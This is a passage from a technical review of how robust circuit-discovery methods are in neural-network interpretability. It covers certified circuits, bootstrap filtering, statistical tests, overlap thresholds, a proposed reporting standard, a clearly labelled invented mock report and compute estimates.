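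The proof supports a weaker claim than the theorem. It shows that a certified edge keeps its majority, but not that the edge stays above the vote threshold. Suppose an edge appears in every run on the original dataset, and someone adds a prompt whose presence always makes the discovery method drop that edge. With p_del = 0.9, the new prompt survives in 10% of runs, so the edge's frequency falls to 0.90. The edge still has a majority, but at π = 0.95 the method now abstains and the edge leaves the circuit. The guarantee therefore rules out a reversal from a clear "in" to a majority "out", but a rerun on the edited dataset can still return a different circuit.

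The evidence that a network has stable circuits is how many components reach the threshold and how well they work together. A large radius is not evidence of this, because the radius depends only on π and p_del.

### What certification changed in GPT-2 and image models

Anani's group used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts for discovery and 100 for each test. In their version of the Greater-Than task, the right answer is the next year, while the usual version accepts any later year. The table gives the size of each method's circuit at its highest accuracy. The "altered" prompts add distracting text.

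| Test | EAP-IG: edges kept | EAP-IG: accuracy | Certified: edges kept | Certified: accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 100% | 12.9% | 100% | 9 |
| IOI-Hard | 20% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 50 |
| IOI, altered | 80% | 99% | 48.7% | 100% | 8 |
| IOI-Hard, altered | 30% | 85% | 29.7% | 91% | 42 |
| Greater-Than, altered | 4% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 59 |

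The certified circuits are clearly smaller in five of the six tests. In the remaining test, they answer six more prompts out of 100 correctly. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, many more than most published circuits for this task.

Some of the advantage may come from tuning. For each row, the researchers tried nine combinations of π and p_del and reported the one with the highest accuracy on that test, choosing the smaller circuit in a tie. Plain EAP-IG has neither setting to tune. But with p_del fixed at 0.99, changing π from 0.85 to 0.95 made almost no difference to accuracy at any circuit size, so at least the vote threshold probably needed little tuning.

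Radii of 42 and above require deleting 99% of the prompts. With 100 prompts, one remains on average, and about 37% of runs would have none, so the outcome depends partly on how the code handles an empty dataset. At this deletion rate, the vote mostly keeps edges that discovery would select when run on nearly any single prompt. If half the prompts use one template and half another, an edge that matters for only one template is unlikely to be certified.

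The vision experiments looked for the channels that ResNet-101, an image classifier, uses to recognise each of 100 kinds of object. On ordinary ImageNet images, certified circuits kept 34% of channels and reached 95% accuracy, while the uncertified method kept 70% and reached 83%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, accuracy was 94% with certified circuits and 60% with the uncertified method.

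The complete network scored only 7% on ImageNet-A, so these circuits don't reproduce what it does. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. Testing the circuits on other classes would show how much of the gain comes from this bias. The features kept in the circuits are more encouraging. For digital watches, certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many excluded channels responded to hands and wrists.

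A majority vote over the same 1,000 runs also improved on the uncertified circuits, but by less, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging achieves. The proof itself probably doesn't affect accuracy, because an ordinary 95% vote on the same runs would select nearly the same channels.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate covers only edits to the dataset. In every run, the discovery method keeps a fixed share of the components, and the certificate applies only to that edge budget. The scoring formula, the ablation and the task metric are also fixed. Anani and colleagues compare the circuits found at many budgets, but they don't certify that a component survives a change of budget. A researcher who wants certified edges at both 200 and 400 edges per run has to certify each budget separately.

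Stronger certificates also need more data. With 50 images per class, accuracy dropped noticeably at radii of 11 and 59, because deletion left zero to three images in most runs. With 1,000 images, certified circuits at a radius of 59 beat the uncertified ones on all five image collections.

The extra computation can be small. For ResNet-101, certification took 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run, because the code scores each image once and reuses the scores in all 1,000 runs. ACDC, by contrast, would need a full search for each run.

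Repeating the certification with 40 random seeds gave a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. Every repeat used the same images, so this figure shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the votes. It doesn't measure how similar the circuits would be with new images.

### Filtering edges by bootstrap

In the 2025 competition on the *MIB* benchmark, Nikankin and colleagues used resampling to remove unreliable edges before selection. They drew ten bootstrap samples, computed EAP-IG scores on each, and worked out an interval for every edge:

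mean score ± 1.96 · s/√B,

where s is the standard deviation of the edge's scores across the B samples. An edge stays in the running only if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed significance threshold, on the side of its sign. The usual selection rule then picks edges from those that remain, up to the edge budget.

The number of bootstrap samples affects which edges pass. Suppose an edge has a mean score of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.020, and the threshold is zero. With ten samples, the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.022, so the filter removes the edge. With 100 samples, it runs from 0.006 to 0.014 and the edge stays, although the prompts are the same. The standard deviation across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty from the limited set of prompts. Dividing it by √B, where B is the number of bootstrap samples, instead estimates the uncertainty in the bootstrap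 average, so almost any edge with a nonzero average would pass with enough samples.

The table shows the effect of the filter alone, with greedy selection, on the benchmark's validation data. Lower is better for CMD, which measures the distance from perfect faithfulness, and higher is better for CPR, which rewards circuits that favour the right answer.

| Model and task | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter |
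|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.097 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.285 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.035 | 5.44 | 5.61 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.326 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.091 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.049 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

The filter raised CPR in all six cases but made CMD worse in four, twice by a large amount. These results don't generally support the suggestion by Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, that removing inconsistent edges may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. An edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others can have an average effect near zero, and removing it may discard something the model uses.

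Performance also varied with the number of samples. For Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions, CPR fell from 1.39 with 5 samples to 1.25 with 10 and 1.08 with 15, which is below the 1.24 achieved without a filter. Users have to choose the number of samples as well as the confidence level, the significance threshold and the edge budget.

### Comparing scores without choosing edges

Comparing two circuits may not require selecting edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines a soft circuit as the full list of edge scores, where each score is the average change in a performance metric when one edge is ablated. It compares two soft circuits by how similar their edge rankings are, using Spearman's rank correlation.

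Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 edges in this graph. The 64 subtasks covered every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. Problems with a longer first number had different soft circuits from problems with a longer second number. Swapping the lengths also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. This suggests the rankings contain information about the model's behavior, but it doesn't establish that the different rankings cause the difference in accuracy.

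Grouping the circuits reintroduces a cutoff. Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 and found about five families. At 0.4 there was only one family, and 80% of the families emerged between 0.58 and 0.79, so 0.6 is close to where the number of families starts to rise steeply. A two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which doesn't use this cutoff, showed similar groups, so the grouping doesn't depend entirely on the choice of 0.6.

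Rank correlation also gives a lot of weight to edges that hardly matter, so it can be low even when two soft circuits agree strongly on the most important edges. If they rank the top 1% of edges identically and order the rest at random, their correlation is only about 0.03. Soft circuits remove the edge budget from the comparison, but the result still depends on the metric, the ablation, the measure of similarity and the way the task is divided. A reader who wants a diagram of the mechanism still has to choose which edges to draw.

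### Testing circuits against a null hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test circuits that researchers have already found. Three strict tests check properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
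- Minimality: the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reverse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Disputed |

The main text describes the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges have a significant effect. The equivalence test can't be run on the two Tracr circuits because they match their models exactly, so neither the circuit nor the model can score higher. Their passes follow from how they were built.

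The equivalence test allows the circuit's share of wins to be between 40% and 60%. The IOI circuit won on 24% of prompts and the other three trained-model circuits on 3% to 10%, all well below that range. A pass on either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes whenever the test doesn't detect a problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss real differences.

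Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. All four circuits from trained models did more damage when removed than random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the network. These circuits fail the strict tests but are far from random. Researchers can make the comparison easier or harder by changing the size of the random circuits.

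The minimality test comes closest to replacing a cutoff. It measures how much removing each edge changes the circuit's score. For comparison, it adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the path's new edges, and records the change, repeating this thousands of times. It flags a circuit edge as unnecessary if its effect is clearly below the 90th percentile of the effects of the randomly added edges. Shi and colleagues propose the test as a principled way to set ACDC's τ, which would then depend on the effects of presumably irrelevant edges instead of a guess.

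They also removed edges one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The Greater-Than circuit stayed faithful after losing about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. Even in the docstring circuit, some edges could be removed without any loss of faithfulness. The random edges in that small model had effects of almost exactly zero, so an edge could count as significant while having almost no effect.

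Researchers still have to choose the percentile, the significance level, the ablation and how to draw random paths. The comparison also assumes that the added paths are irrelevant. If the circuit is incomplete, some of them will carry useful information, which raises the threshold for keeping an edge and makes the circuit's own edges look unnecessary.

Redundant edges such as A and B are a problem for this test too, because it could flag both, and deleting every flagged edge at once would then destroy the behaviour.

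## What a robustness report should contain

A robustness report shows how much a circuit depends on the choices made in finding it. Researchers have proposed several parts of such a report, from minimum overlap scores to panels of tests. Recent papers differ a lot in how they choose and disclose their cutoffs.

### Cutoffs in five recent papers

The five papers compared here date from 2025 and 2026. They came from a reading list on circuit robustness and one arXiv search for work on circuit stability, so they probably disclose more than a typical circuit paper. This sample is too small and selective to show how common any practice is.

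One of the five, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025), trains masks over whole blocks, attention heads and single neurons at the same time. A sparsity coefficient, λ, controls how much the masks remove.

| Paper | Setting | Basis for the value | Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | ACDC's τ, one value per model | Limits on size and faithfulness, then a person's choice | 11 values; neighbouring values re-tested |
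| Haider and colleagues | λ, between 0.7 and 0.95 | A few preliminary runs per task and model | Yes, for accuracy, KL divergence and size |
| Seth and colleagues | 30% of nodes removed | None given | None |
| Anani and colleagues | Edge budget, vote threshold, deletion rate | Highest accuracy on each test | Many budgets; nine pairs of the other two settings |
| Parekh | Node and edge cutoffs | Several pairs by design | Grids of up to 25 pairs |

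All five papers state their settings, and four show some kind of sweep, but the sweeps measure different things. Haider's group found that performance holds up to a λ of about 0.975 in GPT-2 and 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B, then drops sharply. Their plots don't show whether the same heads and neurons stay in the circuit below those values. The λ range from 0.7 to 0.95 is also wider than it looks, because the training objective weights performance by 1 − λ and sparsity by λ. Over that range, the weight on sparsity relative to performance, λ/(1 − λ), rises from 2.3 to 19.

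To reproduce the circuit that Haider and colleagues' method finds, a reader needs both λ and a second cutoff. After training, the method keeps every component whose mask is more likely than not to be above zero. Haider and colleagues don't count this cutoff as a hyperparameter, since they describe λ as the only one.

Seth's group could have added a sweep with little extra computation, since their library's example code prunes a model by 10%, 30% and 50% from one saved set of scores. The fixed 30% setting also affects their comparison of methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ACDC scored 0.21 for faithfulness and EAP-IG scored 1.00. ACDC's circuits can be any size, and Seth and colleagues attribute its low score to forcing its circuit into a fixed number of nodes. A sweep would have shown how much of the gap comes from this constraint.

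A report should also identify the data used to choose the cutoff, because choosing by test accuracy, as Anani's group did, tends to make the reported score too high. Bayat Makou's group chose their cutoff, τ, on their mixed-word control condition, so the choice couldn't favour any of the word bands they later compared.

A larger survey would have to cover whole papers, including appendices, which is where Haider's group explain their choice of λ. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, show the problem with reading only part of a paper. They checked whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, and found no section devoted to them in any of ten papers. They report the same for 30 papers, but there the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what the main text contains. The coders also agreed on how far the papers disclose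 assumptions in only 57% of those cases. Publishing the coding rules and the evidence for each paper, as Lin and Liu did, would still be good practice for a survey of cutoffs.

### What researchers have proposed

Méloux and colleagues make three recommendations for circuit papers:

- Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, and report the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and the variation in circuit error. They suggest an average index above 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.
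- Test how the circuit changes with the method's hyperparameters, and say so if the mechanism appears under only one set of them.
- Vary the intervention instead of relying on one. When they added noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, for example, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

They call the 0.8 figure tentative and ask for a wider discussion of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that researchers should run discovery several times and keep the edges that most runs select. Before claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms, researchers should also test each circuit on the other's prompts.

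CircuitKIT, a library by Seth and colleagues, offers six tests: faithfulness under patching, faithfulness under ablation, stability across samples of prompts, robustness to altered prompts, comparison with other circuits of the same size, and transfer to a related task. An optional seventh test repeats circuit discovery to check whether changes to the model based on the circuit have consistent effects.

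A report should include a panel of tests because one circuit can do well on one test and badly on another. Across twelve combinations of model and task, patching scores were between 0.91 and 1.00, while ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour when the rest of the network received corrupted activations, but its output favoured compliance when the rest was set to zero. All six tests in the panel evaluate a circuit of fixed size, so the report also needs a sweep over circuit sizes.

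The website Mechanistic Validity proposes a sweep in which a researcher varies the threshold, tracks the circuit's size, contents and faithfulness, and computes the elasticity of its size. Its home page names no author or institution, and its taxonomy page lists 16 May 2026 as its last update. The site gives no data or derivation for its numerical limits. It labels a gap of under 5% between discovery and new conditions "robust" and one of over 25% "fragile", but has no label for 15% to 25%. It also splits the total gap into separate parts for prompts, settings and methods, which ignores choices that matter only in combination. The site is useful as a list of questions, but researchers shouldn't use its limits to decide whether a circuit passes.

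In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a stricter procedure. Researchers derive a prediction from the mechanism and register it before they generate the test data. They then intervene on the model at several strengths, with controls, and check whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. Registering the rule for choosing a cutoff would also help, because researchers couldn't then adjust it to get the circuit that looks best.

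### Reporting many defensible analyses

Psychologists have a similar problem. They can often exclude participants, define variables and choose a statistical model in many reasonable ways, and a paper usually reports one of them. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Specification-curve analysis, developed by Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, sorts the results by size and plots them above a chart of the choices behind each one. It also tests whether the results as a whole are stronger than expected if there were no real effect.

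A robustness report should track whether the claim itself holds under each combination of settings. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain head belongs to a circuit, and tests every combination of five cutoffs, three ablations, two metrics and two scoring formulas, producing 60 circuits. If the head appears in 40 of them, and the other 20 are exactly the ones that use zero ablation, then the claim depends on the ablation and not on the cutoff. The average overlap between the 60 circuits would not show this. Running the same grid on a network with shuffled weights would show how often a search selects the head when there is no learned circuit to find.

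Mahale's study, which crossed seven choices on IOI and compared the resulting conclusions, comes close to a multiverse analysis.

But inclusion frequency depends on which settings the grid includes. If a head appears in all 20 sensible combinations and none of 20 careless ones, its inclusion frequency is 50%, but dropping the careless combinations raises it to 100%. Parekh therefore describes inclusion frequency as conditional on the chosen set of cutoffs, so it isn't the probability that an edge is real.

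A grid also needs settings that aren't all nested, so that two settings can each keep parts of the circuit that the other removes. Parekh's three pairs of cutoffs were nested, so this couldn't happen. With nine pairs that weren't all nested, the consensus was a graph that no single pair had produced on 42 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on all 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

### What an index of 0.8 means

The minimum suggested by Méloux and colleagues is simple, and a simple rule is more likely to catch on. But very different situations produce an index of about 0.8:

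| Situation | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Two 300-edge circuits, each with 33 edges the other lacks | 0.80 |
| A 400-edge circuit inside a 500-edge one | 0.80 |
| Two random circuits that each keep 89% of the network | 0.80 |
| 100 runs: 90 return one circuit and 10 return an unrelated one (average) | 0.82 |
| Two 6-edge circuits, each with one edge the other lacks | 0.71 |

A threshold of 0.8 is strictest for small circuits. Two circuits of the same size with nine or fewer edges can exceed a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 only if they are identical. Six of the seven IOI circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are that small. In their bootstrap experiments with EAP-IG, only one of eight combinations of model and task exceeds the threshold, and its circuit has a single edge.

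The test is easiest for large circuits because their chance level is high. Correcting for chance helps, but a circuit that grows by more than a quarter still scores below 0.8.

The average also hides rare failures. In the table's fourth row, one run in ten returns a completely different circuit, and the method still passes. A histogram of the pairwise indices would show two separate groups.

Méloux and colleagues also point out that the index treats all edges as equally important. A weighted version adds up the smaller of each edge's two scores and divides by the sum of the larger ones, counting an edge's score as zero in a circuit that omits it. Suppose two circuits share edges with scores of 0.90 and 0.40, and each has one further edge with a score of 0.05. The ordinary index is 2/4, or 0.50, while the weighted one is 1.30/1.40, or 0.93. Reporting both would show whether the instability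 is confined to weak edges, but not whether those edges matter together, as redundant ones can.

The index's main limitation is that it does not measure function. Bayat Makou's circuits were interchangeable despite low overlap, while a method that always picks the same useless edges would score 1. A claim about function therefore does not need an index above 0.8, and a claim about edges needs more than that. The index is more useful for identifying low values that need explaining than as a pass mark.

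### A standard matched to the claim

The standard below is this reference's own synthesis of these proposals and the experiments behind them. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are judgements. Every report would share a core:

- State the graph and its total number of edges, the metric, the ablation and every cutoff, including rounding rules and the pruning of disconnected edges.
- Use separate prompts to find circuits, to choose the cutoff and to run the final test. Write down the rule for choosing the cutoff before running the final test.
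- Sweep the cutoff from about a quarter of the reported circuit's size to about four times that size, and give the size and faithfulness at each step.
- Repeat discovery on new prompts, and with new seeds or visiting orders if the method depends on them. Report how often each edge or component appears.
- Repeat discovery and testing with at least one other kind of ablation.
- Run the same search on a network with shuffled weights, as a negative control.

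The remaining tests depend on what the paper claims.

| | Exact edges | Components | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Inclusion frequency of each edge, plus containment, sizes and chance level | The same for heads and MLP blocks | Whether each step recurs, even in other components |
| Test on the model | Keep only the selected edges | Ablate the named components, singly and together | Swap intermediate results between prompts and predict the output |
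| Transfer | New prompts of the same form | New wording as well | New sentence forms, and prompts on which rival algorithms disagree |
| Extra control | Random edges between the same components | Random components of the same type and layer | A model known to use a different algorithm |

Claims about exact edges need the most evidence. Finding that smaller circuits are contained in larger ones doesn't count as evidence for them if the circuits come from a sweep over one fixed list of scores. A claim that an edge is necessary, or that the circuit is the only one, should also be tested by searching for a second circuit while penalising the edges of the first. For a group of redundant edges, the report should count how often at least one of them appears. A certificate like that of Anani and colleagues could replace the resampling entry at one edge budget, but not the sweep.

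For components, the main risk is a baseline that makes the circuit look better than it is. Circuits often include most of the MLP blocks, so a random baseline should contain as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the circuit does. The report should include ablations of the named components together as well as singly, because backups can compensate for a component that is ablated alone.

Neither low overlap nor high transfer is decisive evidence about which algorithm a circuit implements. It is much more informative to test the circuit on prompts for which rival algorithms give different outputs, such as the long lists that Gao and colleagues used to test their bracket-counting circuit.

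Agreement on individual prompts can help, but it has a chance level too. In Pythia models of 160M parameters and above, pairs of circuits from Bayat Makou's study were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated.

If a claim fails at some reasonable settings, researchers should narrow it instead of reporting only the settings that support it. They can still report a head that appears only at loose cutoffs as a possible member of the circuit.

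### A mock report

This example uses a hypothetical paper claiming that 12 attention heads in GPT-2 small determine the closing quotation mark in a sentence. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Result (invented) |
|---|---|
| Method | EAP-IG with the greedy rule; 32,491-edge graph; corrupted-prompt ablation; KL divergence for scoring |
| Choice of cutoff | Smallest of five edge budgets to reach 85% of the model's logit difference on 200 selection prompts: 400 edges |
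| Final test | 83% on 500 new prompts, keeping only the selected edges |
| Sweep | 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 edges recover 41%, 66%, 83%, 90% and 94% |
| Edges over 100 samples of prompts | Average Jaccard index 0.58 (chance 0.006); containment 0.73; 190 edges appear in at least 90 runs |
| Heads over the same samples | All 12 appear in at least 95 runs at 200 edges and above, and 9 do at 100 edges |
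| Other ablations | 11 of the 12 heads remain with mean ablation and 8 with zero ablation |
| Effect of ablating heads | The 12 heads together: accuracy falls 38 points. Random heads from the same layers: 3 points |
| Transfer | 81% on reworded prompts; 52% on quotations inside quotations |
| Shuffled network | No circuit recovers more than 6% |
| Revised claim | Eight heads take part under every ablation tested, and four more under some of them. The claim covers simple quotations only |

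The mock circuit would fail the 0.8 bar, but that doesn't matter much because the paper makes no claim about exact edges. The paper still needs to add to its original claim that four heads depend on the ablation and that the circuit recovers only about half of the behaviour on nested quotations, since the 83% alone shows neither.

The mock report also does not identify an algorithm, because its tests cover which heads take part but not what each head passes to the next.

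### How many runs this takes

The compute required depends mostly on whether the method has to start again for each cutoff. EAP-IG can reuse the same scores for every cutoff, so a thorough plan of 100 samples, three ablations and two networks (trained and shuffled) would take 600 scoring runs.

A researcher can avoid most of those runs by scoring each prompt once, storing the scores and resampling them, which leaves six runs. For 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, the scores for each ablation take up about 130 MB. Prompts from a new source would still need new runs, because resampling only draws from the existing set.

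ACDC and mask methods do have to start again for each cutoff. For them, 31 runs would cover a reduced plan:

- 7 cutoffs on one set of prompts
- 10 new sets of prompts at the chosen cutoff
- 5 visiting orders or training seeds
- 2 other ablations at 3 cutoffs each
- 3 cutoffs on the shuffled network

The table combines these plans with published times for GPT-2. The times for EAP-IG and ACDC are from Seth and colleagues and include a short evaluation, while the other two are from Haider and colleagues. The two groups probably used different hardware, so the totals are rough.

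| Method | Time per run | Runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, stored scores | 87 seconds | 6 | 9 minutes |
| EAP-IG, everything rerun | 87 seconds | 600 | 15 hours |
| Multi-granular node pruning | 350 seconds | 31 | 3 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 31 | 24 hours |
| ACDC | 3,322 seconds | 31 | 29 hours |

Testing the circuits for faithfulness would add to these totals, especially in the first row. The ACDC figure could also be much higher, since the plan would take almost a week at the speed Bhaskar and colleagues measured.

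Larger models need more compute. Bayat Makou's group put their full extraction pipeline at about 736 GPU-hours. That is at most about 10 GPU-hours for each of the 75 main circuits on average, so 31 runs on a model with average compute needs would take up to about 300. This is a real obstacle for a small research group, so it makes sense to run the sweep first with a method that needs less compute and save the more compute-intensive one for the settings where the claim seems to change.

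Cutting the number of repeats saves the most time but makes the inclusion frequencies less certain. If an edge appears in all of 100 independent runs, its true frequency is at least 97% with 95% confidence. With 10 runs the lower bound is 74%, and with 3 it is 37%. Even if an edge appears in all three runs, then, a paper can't rule out that it would be missing from most future runs.
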